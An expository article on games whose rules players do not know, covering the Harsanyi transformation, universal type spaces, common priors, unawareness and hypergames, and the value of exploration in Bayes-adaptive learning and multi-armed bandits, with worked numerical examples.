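A type can hold only what an analyst can express as a payoff or a belief, so the Harsanyi transformation covers a player's ignorance only if it fits one of these forms. Harsanyi claimed that all ignorance of the rules does, because it reduces to ignorance of payoffs. Even players who can see every money prize may not know one another's payoffs, since they may not know how much risk each would take for a larger prize.

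Uncertainty about who is playing can also be treated as a type. Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, include everyone who might be in the game and, in the versions where someone is absent, give that person only one usable action, "non-participation". This turns uncertainty about the players into uncertainty about strategies, which Harsanyi had already turned into uncertainty about payoffs.

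### The cost of an unavailable move

Harsanyi's weakest step is to give an unavailable strategy a prohibitively low payoff. This is harmless if the player knows the payoff is low, but a player who is still learning which moves are available does not know this.

Suppose a player has two buttons. Button A pays one chip. Button B either pays three chips or is dead, and the player thinks these equally likely. Pressing a dead button does nothing, and the player can still press A afterwards. Trying B first therefore earns two chips on average, which is better than pressing A straight away. The device treats the dead button as a live one that costs 1,000 chips. Trying B then earns (3 − 1,000)/2 = −498.5 chips on average, so the player should press A instead.

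Harsanyi's two descriptions of the army's ignorance about enemy guns suggest calling the strategy "press B" and leaving the player unsure what pressing it does, which removes the low payoff. This repair matters most for a learner that starts with no beliefs. If seven of ten buttons are "unavailable" and pressing each of those costs 1,000 chips, a learner that tries every button once loses 7,000 chips to get information that would have been free in the original game.

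The device has a second weakness, which shows even when everyone knows all the payoffs. It relies on players avoiding very low payoffs, and so on their being rational. Stuart and Hu (2002), in *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, showed that without common belief in rationality, the transformation need not preserve what follows from the players' beliefs. (Common belief in rationality means that everyone believes everyone is rational, believes that everyone believes it, and so on.)

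For example, a general must choose between a safe road, worth 2, and a bridge, worth 3 if it holds and −100 if the enemy blows it up. The general is certain that the enemy has no explosives, so the bridge is better even if the enemy is irrational. In the rewritten game, the enemy does have the strategy "blow up the bridge", but with a terrible payoff for the enemy. If the general thinks there is a 5% chance that the enemy is irrational and will do it anyway, the bridge is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 100 = −2.15, and the general takes the road.

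Stuart and Hu also found a remedy, using a model from Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, in which a type specifies what a player does as well as the player's payoffs and beliefs. An analyst can then state directly that the general believes the bridge will stand, without deriving that belief from the assumption that the enemy will act sensibly.

### A space that holds every belief

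A player's type includes both their payoffs and their beliefs, including beliefs about other players' beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi did not prove that one object could hold this whole infinite sequence. Mertens and Zamir (1985) proved it in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* by constructing the sequence level by level.

A belief hierarchy starts from a set S of possible games. In face-up Kuhn poker, for example, S could have two members, the game with the usual rule and the game with the lowball rule. A player's first-order belief is then a single number, the probability they assign to the lowball rule. Their second-order belief is a probability distribution over pairs, each consisting of a rule and a probability that the opponent might assign to the lowball rule.

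Mertens and Zamir impose two conditions. A player's beliefs at one level must agree with the same player's beliefs at the level below about everything that both cover, and players must be certain of their own beliefs. They then prove that the levels converge to a well-defined set T of types, which satisfies

T = the set of all probability distributions on S × Tⁿ⁻¹,

where n is the number of players. In the poker example, a type is a probability distribution over the rule and the opponent's type. As a definition, this would be circular, since types appear on both sides, but Mertens and Zamir built T from the levels first and derived the equation afterwards.

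They call the result the *universal* type space generated by S. Any type space an analyst might write down for the same S, such as the one for two firms with low or high costs, corresponds to a part of it, as long as the analyst has not listed the same beliefs twice under different names. Harsanyi's shortcut therefore loses no generality. The universal space is infinite even when S has only two members, but Mertens and Zamir also proved that finite type spaces can approximate any such part as closely as one likes, which gives some justification for working with small tables.

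A game may have no Bayesian equilibrium when the players' types can be anything in the universal type space. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) cites an example by Friedenberg and Meier in which the game has finitely many actions.

### Whether players share a prior

The universal type space includes every possible belief, but it doesn't supply a common prior, the single distribution from which Harsanyi's chance move draws the types. With two players of two types each, a common prior exists only if the players' odds ratios match, as they did for the firms, where both were six. Mertens and Zamir observe that a common prior generally doesn't exist.

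They also showed that players can test for a common prior. A player lists the combinations of types they consider possible, adds every combination that those types consider possible, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The player then checks whether one distribution could produce the beliefs of all the types on the list. If none could, the players have no common prior. If one could, it is the only one, and the other players will find it too, provided that nobody has ruled out the true combination.

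The proviso is a real one. In one of their examples, told here with firms, the common prior is as follows.

| | Firm 2 has low costs | Firm 2 has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 has low costs** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Firm 1 has high costs** | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Suppose firm 1 has low costs and firm 2 has high costs. But firm 1 is certain that firm 2's costs are low, and firm 2 is certain that firm 1's are high. Both carry out the test, find the same prior and accept it, although it assigns probability zero to their actual situation.

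Testing for a common prior requires knowing the players' beliefs of every order. Lipman (2003) proved in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* that if the players in a finite model have different priors but agree on which states are possible, then for any number N, another finite model has a common prior and exactly the same beliefs up to order N. Even knowing two firms' beliefs up to the hundredth order would therefore not show that they lacked a common prior, unless they disagreed about what was possible.

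The assumption is very strong in one sense and nearly empty in another, and its critics and defenders have argued mostly about whether it is meaningful. Harsanyi argued that some conflicts between players' beliefs are spurious and vanish once the analyst adds the omitted information to the types.

In the face-up poker game, for example, suppose the first player puts the probability of the lowball rule at 0.1 and the second player at 0.4. Perhaps both started at 0.4, and the first player then noticed a clue that is six times as likely under the usual rule. The first player's odds on lowball fall from 2/3 to 1/9, a probability of 0.1. If the first player's type includes the clue, the two players share a prior again.

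Robert Aumann made this a general principle. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes him as writing in 1998 that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". In 1987, Aumann had argued that anyone who takes a Bayesian view of the world must accept equilibrium as a consequence, and the argument relied on a common prior.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that the prior can be read in two ways and that neither supports Aumann's conclusion. If a type only summarizes what a player believes now, there was no earlier stage at which the players had no private information, so asking what they believed then is meaningless. If the prior is instead a belief the players really held at an earlier stage, Gul considers the theory distinctly non-Bayesian. Bayesian theory requires one person's probabilities to be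 consistent with each other, but it does not require two people to start from the same ones.

Aumann's side can answer the objection that a common prior is meaningless, because economists have found ways to state the assumption using only players' current beliefs. One way uses expectations of expectations. Suppose firm 1 estimates the probability that both firms have low costs, firm 2 estimates firm 1's estimate, firm 1 estimates that, and so on. A second sequence starts with firm 2 instead. A common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity the firms might estimate this way, the two sequences converge to the same number and everyone knows it.

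In the previous section's table, both sequences settle on 0.3, the prior probability that both firms have low costs. If we change one belief, as before, so that a high-cost firm 2 thinks firm 1 is equally likely to have low or high costs, the sequence that starts with firm 1 settles on about 0.367 and the one that starts with firm 2 on about 0.333. We can see from this difference that the firms' beliefs conflict, without imagining a time before they knew their costs.

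This shows that the assumption has content, but not why rational players should satisfy it. In a 2016 working paper, Hedoin considers Aumann's defence purely formal and proposes to explain common priors by symmetric reasoning, in which people expect others to reason from shared evidence as they do.

Dekel and Siniscalchi note in their survey *Epistemic Game Theory* that when the uncertainty concerns outside facts, rather than the players' own choices, a common prior is equivalent to the absence of betting. Suppose the two poker players openly hold probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 for the lowball rule, and the first offers to pay three chips if the rule applies and to receive one chip if it does not. The first expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 chips, and the second expects to gain 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 chips.

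If they share a prior, the second player will interpret the offer as a sign that the first player has seen a clue. The second player will then also adopt the probability 0.1, expect to lose 0.6 chips, and refuse. When people bet on matters of fact, each knowing that the other is keen to take the opposite side, their betting is therefore evidence against a shared prior, unless they bet for fun.

Much of game theory works without a common prior. In his lecture slides *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2023) gives each player a separate prior and keeps the usual definition of Bayesian equilibrium, since each type needs only its own beliefs to choose an action. He calls the initial draw of types a metaphor, because nobody supposes that the players really started out equally ignorant and then learned their types. But his players must still know the whole structure of the game,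 including what every type of every player believes.

### Analysis without a prior

An analyst can also leave beliefs out of the game's description and ask what rational players might do whatever they believe about the rules. Battigalli calls the remaining structure a game with payoff uncertainty, and one of his examples shows how much a prior adds. Either rule X or rule Y is in force, and only player 1 knows which. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

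| | Player 2 picks left | Player 2 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule X, player 1 picks A** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Rule X, player 1 picks B** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Rule Y, player 1 picks A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Rule Y, player 1 picks B** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

Under rule X, player 1 does better with A whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can work this out. Right is better for player 2 only when the rule is X and player 1 picks A, so player 2 should pick right if the probability of X is above one half and left if it is below. Without a prior, either choice is reasonable. Under rule Y, player 1 should then pick A if left is at least twice as likely as right, and B otherwise. Player 1 can reasonably expect either left or right, so the analysis excludes only B under rule X.

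The choices that survive this kind of reasoning are called *rationalizable*. Each is a best response to some belief about the others, who in turn choose best responses to beliefs of their own, and so on. These beliefs don't have to be correct.

Now suppose the players share a common prior. If it puts the probability of rule X at 0.49, player 2 picks left, and player 1 picks A under either rule. At 0.51, player 2 picks right, and player 1 switches to B under rule Y. This change of two percentage points raises player 1's payoff under rule Y from 1 to 2, even though rule X is not in force. An analyst who doesn't know the prior that accurately should not trust the sharper prediction.

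Battigalli proves that every Bayesian equilibrium, under any beliefs the analyst might add, uses only rationalizable choices. Conversely, some set of beliefs, possibly with different priors for different players, has an equilibrium in which all the rationalizable choices appear. Leaving out the prior therefore gives the same predictions as allowing every possible prior. The analyst can also roughly restrict beliefs without specifying a prior. In the example, assuming that player 2 considers X less likely than Y, and that player 1 knows this, is enough to predict A and left.

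### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

All of these methods, with or without a prior, start from a list of possible rules. In Mertens and Zamir's construction the list is the set S, and their type space is universal only relative to S. It contains every belief a player could have about the games in S and no belief about any other game.

A player may fail to list a possibility because it has never occurred to them. This is called *unawareness*, and it differs from giving the possibility a low or even zero probability. A player who thinks a third concert tonight is very unlikely can raise that probability on seeing a poster, by multiplying the prior probability by how well a third concert explains the poster. A player who has never conceived of a third concert can't do this calculation, because they have no prior probability for it.

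An example from the economic literature on unawareness shows that the difference affects play. Two friends want to spend the evening together and must choose separately between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. The first friend knows there is also a Mozart concert and can mention it or keep quiet. The second friend is unaware of it. Each cell gives the first friend's payoff, then the second's.

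| | Second goes to Bach | Second goes to Stravinsky | Second goes to Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First goes to Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **First goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First goes to Mozart** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

If the first friend mentions Mozart, the second will go to that concert, because it earns at least 4 and the others earn at most 3. The first friend will go too and get 2. If the first friend keeps quiet, the last column disappears from the second friend's game. The first friend can then get 3 if both go to Bach. The first friend does better by keeping quiet if the chance of the second going to Bach is more than two in three.

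If the second friend instead knows about the Mozart concert but can go only if the first friend hands over a ticket, the second friend can learn something when no ticket arrives. The first friend has given up a sure payoff of 2, which makes sense only if the first friend is going to Bach and hoping for 3, so the second friend goes to Bach as well. An unaware friend can't reason this way, because someone who has never heard of the Mozart concert doesn't notice that nobody mentioned it.

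An ordinary game tree cannot represent the unaware friend. Each information set contains nodes of that same tree, so a player who moves in it knows of every move in the tree. Economists have solved this by using several trees. When the first friend keeps quiet, the second friend's information set lies in a smaller tree with two concerts and no opening move by the first friend.

Playing a game with unawareness can change it. Suppose the friends face the same choice every week, and one week the first friend tires of Bach and goes to hear Mozart alone. If the second friend finds out, their old way of playing ends and the three-column table applies to both of them. As long as players do not forget, each discovery adds to what they are aware of, and since the number of actions is finite, the discoveries must eventually stop.

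They may well stop before everyone knows everything. If both friends go to Bach every week, the second friend never sees any hint of a third concert. The first friend, who earns 3 instead of 2, has no reason to mention it.

### Hypergames

Operations researchers developed another way, without types, to describe players who have the wrong game in mind. In a *hypergame*, each player has their own complete game, called a subjective game, and believes that everyone else sees the same one, so only the analyst knows that the games differ.

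Sasaki and Kijima open their 2012 paper with an example in which two players each either give way or hold firm (the names of the moves are added here). Player 1 believes they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where holding firm is better whatever the other player does, while Player 2 believes they are playing chicken, where holding firm is better only if the other gives way.

| | Payoffs as player 1 sees them | Payoffs as player 2 sees them |
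|---|---|---|
| **Both give way** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Only player 2 holds firm** | 1, 4 | 2, 4 |
| **Only player 1 holds firm** | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Both hold firm** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 holds firm and expects player 2 to do the same. Player 2's game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and in each exactly one player gives way. If player 2 holds firm, expecting player 1 to give way, player 1 sees what they expected and player 2 gets the worst result in player 2's table. If player 2 gives way, player 2 sees what they expected, while player 1 wonders why anyone would give way in a prisoner's dilemma. In either case, only one player gets evidence of a mistake.

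Sasaki and Kijima proved that any hypergame of this simple kind can be rewritten as a Bayesian game. Each player gets one type for each view of the game. In the example, each player has a "dilemma" type and a "chicken" type, and each type is certain that the other player has the same view. If a view leaves out an action, the analyst puts it back with a payoff of minus infinity for the player who uses it. An outcome in which each player chooses an equilibrium action from their own subjective game corresponds to a Bayesian equilibrium of the new game, and vice versa. In *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (2016), they extended the rewriting to players who have views about one another's views.

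The rewritten games never have consistent priors in Sasaki and Kijima's sense, which requires the prior to describe the players' actual types. In the example, a dilemma type actually faces a chicken type, and both are certain that this cannot happen. A prior that gave equal probability to "two dilemma types" and "two chicken types" would give every type the right beliefs, but it would give the actual combination probability zero.

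The rewriting works for predicting a single round even if its account of what the players think is false. Sasaki and Kijima point out that it can fail once the players see what happened. In another of their examples, player 2 has an action that is missing from player 1's view. Player 2 believes that this action earns 5, more than any other could, if player 1 plays a certain move. In the Bayesian version, player 1 has always known about the action and believes that it gives player 2 minus infinity. If player 2 took it, player 1 would have to conclude that player 2 had chosen a disastrous payoff. A player 1 who was simply unaware of the action would realize that they had overlooked it and might decide that it was a clever move. The two versions of player 1 agree about the first round but may play the second quite differently.

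A hypergame alone does not determine which version applies, because player 1 may have considered the missing action and dismissed it. Playing the game does not always correct the error either. In an earlier paper, *Preservation of Misperceptions*, Sasaki and Kijima modelled players who may revise their view of the game after each round, and studied the cases where the result gives them no reason to, so their misperceptions persist.

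### Small worlds and large worlds

Harsanyi's method of splitting every unknown into possible cases came from Bayesian decision theory, and the statistician Leonard Savage had already considered its limits in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). One of his examples is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. Savage lists two states of the world, "good" and "rotten", and works out the result of each action in each state.

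The cook may not know the result of each action, for instance whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage handled this by counting four states, because the egg may be good or rotten and one rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelette. In principle, one can keep splitting states until each action has exactly one result in each state. Harsanyi treated unknown rules in the same way, using types instead of states.

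Savage did not think that people could do this for life as a whole. They would have to consider every possible course of action for the rest of their lives, in every state of the world, and choose one now. He called the idea ridiculous, and said that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Chess has known rules and no hidden information, so the only difficulty is the number of cases. When the rules are unknown, a player may also be unable to say what the cases are.

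He therefore proposed applying the theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions that keep only the distinctions that matter for the decision. He could give no rule for choosing one and thought that the choice might always be a matter of judgement and experience. In a game with unknown rules, the small world is the list of rules that the players consider possible, and somebody has to draw up that list before anyone can assign probabilities to the rules on it.

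## Why must an agent that does not know the rules explore?

A player can learn from play which of the possible rules applies, but only by making moves whose results depend on the rule. A player who already knows the rules doesn't need to make moves for this purpose.

### Computing a solution and learning one

Garrido-Merchán distinguishes planning from learning, which researchers often conflate. A player who is planning computes a good strategy from the rules, while a player who is learning lacks the rules and has to find a good strategy from the results of play. A planning method may be useless for learning because it takes the rules as its input.

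Kuhn poker is a planning problem because a computer can solve it from the rules alone, without playing a hand. Each player has 64 strategies without randomness, but the computer doesn't have to compare them all. With each card, the first player can take four sequences of actions: check, bet, check and then fold, or check and then call. The second player also has four per card. Counting an empty sequence for the start of the game, each player has thirteen sequences, so thirteen numbers can describe a strategy by how often it produces each one. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best values of many quantities under constraints, then finds the game's value of −1/18.

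The person at the screen with two buttons has no rules to put into such a program. Suppose the left button means "check" or "fold", the right one means "bet" or "call", and this person always presses left. They lose one chip when they fold, and win or lose one chip when both players check. After a thousand hands they have seen only −1 and +1. They would have seen the same numbers if a called bet were worth twenty chips instead of two and the opponent played the same way.

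A player's data depend on the player's own moves, so the effects of an action the player never takes stay unknown however long the game goes on. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because they can see whether it rained whatever they forecast.

An agent that learns in the obvious way may never discover a very good strategy that looked bad at the start. It estimates the rules from the results so far, plays whatever would be best if the estimates were right, and then updates them, so nothing makes it try that strategy. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 warning about this in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*.

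This can happen with a two-armed slot machine. The learner knows that the first arm pays 1 with probability 0.5. The second pays 1 with an unknown probability, and the learner considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. With this uniform prior, its estimate of the probability after *s* payoffs in *n* pulls should be (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose it pulls the unknown arm three times and gets one payoff. Its estimate is now 2/5, so it switches to the known arm. Pulling the known arm gives no information about the other one, so the estimate stays at 2/5 forever. But given one payoff in three pulls, there is still a 5/16 chance, or about 31%, that the unknown arm is better.

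### Why a single play hides the problem

Averaging out a₀, the facts that no player knows, is harmless when the game is played once, but not when the same players play again under the same rules, because their strategies can then depend on earlier results.

In the earlier face-up poker game, a called bet may go to the lower card (the lowball rule). The second player has a queen, faces a program that always bets its king, and thinks the lowball rule has probability 0.2. Folding loses one chip. Calling loses 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 chips on average, so in a single hand the second player should fold.

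Now suppose the player plays two such hands under the same rule. If the analyst averages over the possible rules in each hand separately, the player folds both times and loses two chips. But calling in the first hand reveals the rule. If it is lowball, the player calls again and wins two chips, and otherwise folds and loses one, so the average loss on the second hand is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 chips. The average loss over both hands is 1.6 chips instead of 2.

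The call is a bad bet in the hand in which the player makes it, and it pays for itself in the next. The more hands remain, the less likely the lowball rule has to be:

| Hands to play | Calling the first bet is right if the lowball rule is likelier than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 1 in 7 |
| 10 | 1 in 31 |
| 100 | 1 in 301 |

A player has no such reason to pay to see a hidden card. Seeing the opponent's card at the end of a hand of Kuhn poker may help the player work out the opponent's strategy, but it doesn't help predict the cards in the next hand, because the dealer shuffles and deals again. The rule stays the same from hand to hand, so what the player learns about it remains useful.

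Harsanyi's method still works here if the analyst applies it to the whole series of hands and not to each hand separately. Chance draws the rule once, at the start, and no player sees it. A strategy then specifies what to do after every possible sequence of results. The two-hand calculation above compares strategies of this kind.

### What information is worth

Garrido-Merchán solves the slot machine problem exactly for up to three pulls. With one pull left, the arms tie at 0.5, because the learner's estimate for the unknown arm is also 0.5.

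With two pulls left, starting with the known arm earns 0.5 and leaves the learner where it was, for a total of 1.0. If the learner starts with the unknown arm, it gets a payoff half the time, and its estimate for that arm rises to 2/3, so it pulls the arm again. The other half of the time it gets nothing, the estimate falls to 1/3, and it switches to the known arm. The average total is

0.5 × (1 + 2/3) + 0.5 × (0 + 1/2) = 1.0833.

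With three pulls left, the learner can try the unknown arm first. If that pull succeeds, the remaining two pulls earn 4/3 on average. If it fails, the learner switches to the known arm and earns 1 on average from the remaining two pulls. Trying the unknown arm first therefore earns 0.5 × (1 + 4/3) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.6667 on average, compared with 1.5 for always pulling the known arm.

The difference, 1/6, is the *value of information*, the increase in average payoff from being able to act on what one learns. A learner that pulled the unknown arm three times regardless of the results would average 1.5, the same as with the known arm, so the whole gain comes from switching after a failure. If no result could change what the learner does next, the information would have no value.

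In this example, the learner gives up no expected reward on the first pull by choosing the unknown arm, because both arms have an expected reward of 0.5. But it should be willing to give some up. The last column of the table shows how high the known arm's average reward can be before trying the unknown arm first stops being worthwhile.

| Pulls left | Known arm first | Unknown arm first | Try the unknown arm if the known one pays less than |
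|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0833 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 1.5833 | 1.6667 | 0.591 |

If the known arm yields 0.55 and three pulls remain, trying the other arm first lowers the expected payoff of the first pull by 0.05 but raises the expected total from 1.65 to 1.725. This is *exploration* in the usual sense, choosing an action for what it will reveal despite a lower immediate payoff. The middle columns also show that exploration should come early. A learner that starts with the known arm and tries the other one on the second pull averages 1.5833, because it has one fewer pull in which to use what it learns.

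### Harsanyi's transformation with one player

The same calculation is possible, in principle, for any unknown environment. The standard model is a *Markov decision process*, in which each action by a single agent earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. When the agent doesn't know those probabilities but has a prior over them, finding the plan with the highest average total reward is the *Bayes-adaptive problem*. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, calls it a sort of meta-problem, because a good solution must do well on average over the environments the agent might be in.

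Garrido-Merchán points out that this is the Harsanyi transformation for a game with one player. Chance first draws the unknown rules, θ, from the prior, and they then stay fixed. The agent sees its current state but not θ. The transformation turns incomplete information into imperfect information, as it did for the two firms. Each firm learned its own type, but nobody tells the agent anything about θ, so θ corresponds to a₀ and the agent has to learn about it from results.

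Bayes' rule turns those results into a belief *b*, a probability distribution over the possible rules. The state *s* and the belief *b* together are all that the agent needs in order to decide, and Duff and Barto call the pair a "hyperstate". The value *V* of a hyperstate, meaning the highest average total reward obtainable from it, satisfies an equation given in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field:

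V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) ].

Here *R* is the immediate reward for action *a*, and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. *P* is the probability of reaching *s*′, averaged over the rules the agent considers possible, and *b*′ is the agent's belief after seeing *s*′. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agent explores only because later value depends partly on its next belief, *b*′. The equation contains no separate reward for learning. In the slot machine there is only one state, and the belief consists of the counts of payoffs and failures on the unknown arm. Without the discount, the equation gives the numbers in the table above.

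*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) explains that the rules of the enlarged problem are known, so an agent could solve it before acting and then take the best action at every hyperstate, with no separate rule for when to experiment. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this plan as the optimal solution to the trade-off between exploring and using existing knowledge. Duff and Barto trace the idea to a 1959 paper by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, published eight years before Harsanyi's.

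Garrido-Merchán notes that with several players, an exploratory move may also inform rivals, which can increase the disadvantage of exploring. A single agent has no rivals to hide information from, so exploration is the only part of incomplete information it still faces.

The plan is optimal only relative to the prior. A learner that is certain the unknown arm pays less than half the time will never pull it, and under the equation that choice is optimal. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) point out more generally, in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. The agent's designer therefore still has to list the possible rules, as Savage's small worlds require.

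### Why the optimal plan is out of reach

Duff and Barto illustrate the difficulty with an environment that has only two states and two actions. Each action either leaves the agent where it is or moves it to the other state, so there are four unknown probabilities, one for each combination of state and action. The agent represents its belief about each probability with two counts, so a hyperstate consists of the current state and eight counts.

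At every step, the agent chooses between two actions, each with two possible results, so the tree of possible futures has four branches per step. After twenty steps it has about 1.1 trillion paths. Many of these lead to the same counts and therefore the same belief. A program that merges them has to handle fewer than 900,000 hyperstates at that depth, which is manageable.

In an environment with ten states and four actions, any of the ten states may follow any action, so there are forty branches per step. Twenty steps give about 10³² paths, and even if the program merges everything it can, more than 40 trillion hyperstates remain. Most interesting games are larger. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the enlarged state space as exponentially larger than the original, and *Reinforcement Learning* calls the equation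 computationally intractable.

Slot machines with many arms are the main exception. Pulling one arm leaves the others as they were, so a program can consider each arm by itself. John Gittins and his colleague D. Jones showed in the 1970s that each arm has an index, a single number computed from that arm's own results, and that the best plan is always to pull the arm with the highest index. The index is the payoff rate of a known arm that the learner would find exactly as attractive, which makes it the discounted counterpart of the table's last column. Duff and Barto proposed treating each decision in a larger environment as a separate slot machine and using its indices, but had not yet tested the idea in simulations.

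An agent can also learn the plan instead of computing it. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) points out that once the belief is part of the state, ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate the value of each hyperstate from experience. Another method is to train a neural network with a memory on many environments drawn from the prior, so that it learns to use its memory in place of the belief. Garrido-Merchán describes this as approximating the optimal Bayes-adaptive plan. In both cases the agent trains in simulated environments, so someone must be able to produce many environments resembling the one it will face.

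### Cheaper ways to explore

Most learning programs use simpler rules. Their differences are clear in the case of the learner that got one payoff in three pulls from the unknown arm and would otherwise go back to the known arm for good.

The simplest rule is *dithering*, which means adding randomness to the choice of action. In its most common form, the learner takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all its actions. With ε = 0.1 and two arms, it pulls the unknown arm 5% of the time and will eventually find out if that arm is better. But dithering ignores how much the learner already knows, so unless the designer reduces ε over time, the learner keeps pulling that arm at the same rate even after a thousand failures.

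*Optimism* means treating an action as better than the evidence so far suggests, by an amount that shrinks as the learner tries it. Suppose the learner scores an unknown arm by adding a bonus of 1/√n to its average payoff after *n* pulls. If the arm has paid once in three pulls, the bonus is 0.58 and the arm scores 0.91, against 0.5 for the known arm, so the learner pulls it again. If the arm is in fact better than the known one, the learner earns more by continuing to pull it. If it goes on paying a third of the time, its score falls to 0.5 after 36 pulls and the learner switches to the known arm, having earned about six fewer payoffs than that arm would have given.

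Johanson and colleagues observe that an optimistic agent without prior knowledge of where to be optimistic is driven to try everything everywhere, which is impossible in a large environment. Optimism is also dangerous where some actions cannot be undone.

In *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, the learner draws one possible environment at random from its belief at each turn and acts as if that environment were the real one. Here it draws a payoff probability for the unknown arm and pulls that arm if the number is above 0.5. That happens with probability 5/16, which is also the probability that the unknown arm is the better one. As evidence accumulates, the belief narrows and the learner stops trying the worse arm without anyone having to adjust a setting.

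*Knowledge is reward* presents posterior sampling as a simple approximation to the optimal plan, but it can be a poor one. For example, a device might have ten buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 on every press while the others give nothing. An eleventh button gives a reward of −0.1 and lights up the rewarding button. The player has five presses. A Bayes-adaptive planner presses the eleventh button first and earns −0.1 + 4 = 3.9. Posterior sampling never presses it, because in any environment the learner draws, the best action is to press the rewarding button directly. It tries the ten buttons in turn and averages 1.5. An optimistic learner that knows the eleventh button's reward does the same. Both rules try actions that might be the best, and neither will accept a loss for an action that is useful only for what it reveals.

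### Long sequences of actions

Dithering works worst when a reward comes only after a long series of correct moves. Suppose each step offers two actions, and the learner must take the one that currently looks worse eight times in a row. With ε = 0.1, it takes that action with probability 0.05 at each step, so it needs about 25.6 billion episodes (complete runs of the game) on average to finish the sequence once. A learner that ignored its estimates and chose at random would need 2⁸ = 256. Each extra step multiplies the first number by 20 and the second by 2.

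Johanson and colleagues give trade as an example of such a sequence. An economics textbook might describe one farmer with corn and another with chickens, and assume that each knows what the other has and wants and how to make an exchange. Learning agents that start without knowing what their actions do, or that the other figures on the screen have goals, must first make an exchange by accident, because learning can only strengthen behaviour that has already occurred.

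Methods that keep track of what they have tried can avoid this exponential growth when the number of states is moderate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the best methods need a number of episodes that grows as

S · A · H³ / d²,

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in an episode, and *d* how far below the best possible average result the learner may end up.

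A chain with as many states as steps, two actions and a reward of 1 at the end allows a rough comparison, with *d* = 0.5. For thirty steps, the formula gives about 6.5 million episodes, while random play needs about 1.07 billion to complete the sequence once. For eight steps, the formula gives about 33,000 and random play needs 256. The formula covers the worst case, so a careful method may need far fewer episodes in a particular game, but for short games the formula gives no reason to prefer a careful method to random play.

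In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) trained programs to play two-player games by copying an expert that played an equilibrium strategy. To be hard to beat, such a program must learn what the expert would do even in positions the expert would rarely reach, because an opponent may steer the game there. One player therefore explores while the expert plays the other side, and the program records the expert's replies. Viano and colleagues compared exploration rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations with choosing every action uniformly at random.

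On a small five-by-five grid, random exploration and exploration with a bonus both quickly brought the program's *exploitability* to zero, meaning that an opponent playing the best possible counter-strategy gained nothing beyond what equilibrium play would give. Random exploration did slightly better. In the second game, the explorer could reach the crucial position only by making one particular sequence of seven choices between two actions, which random play produces about once in 2⁷ = 128 episodes. Random exploration struggled there, while exploration with a bonus again reached zero.

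Viano and colleagues conclude that random exploration can be a practical replacement in simple games with short horizons. Their explorers had an easier task than an agent alone in an unknown game, because they only had to reach each position, where an expert supplied the right move. The grid is also easier to explore randomly than the chain, because many routes lead to the same square and a random walk doesn't have to find a particular one.

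## What can players learn about the game from one another's play?

A lone player learns about the rules only from the results of its own actions. When several people play the same game repeatedly, each can also learn from what the others do, because someone who knows a rule tends to act on it. For example, a firm that keeps its prices very low probably has low costs. The firm knows that its rival can infer this, so it has to decide how much of its knowledge to use.

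### One player knows the rules

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this choice in the 1960s, using a model that Renault treats as standard in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. Chance picks one of several zero-sum games, with probabilities that both players know, and tells only player 1 which game it picked. The two then play that game round after round, each seeking the best long-run average payoff. After each round both see the moves, but player 2 does not see the payoffs, which would often reveal which game was picked. Renault compares this to traders who bargain over an asset whose final value is revealed only at the end.

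In the simplest example, chance picks game A or game B with even odds. Each cell shows how much player 1 wins from player 2.

| | Player 2 picks left | Player 2 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Game A, player 1 picks top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Game A, player 1 picks bottom** | 0 | 0 |
| **Game B, player 1 picks top** | 0 | 0 |
| **Game B, player 1 picks bottom** | 0 | 1 |

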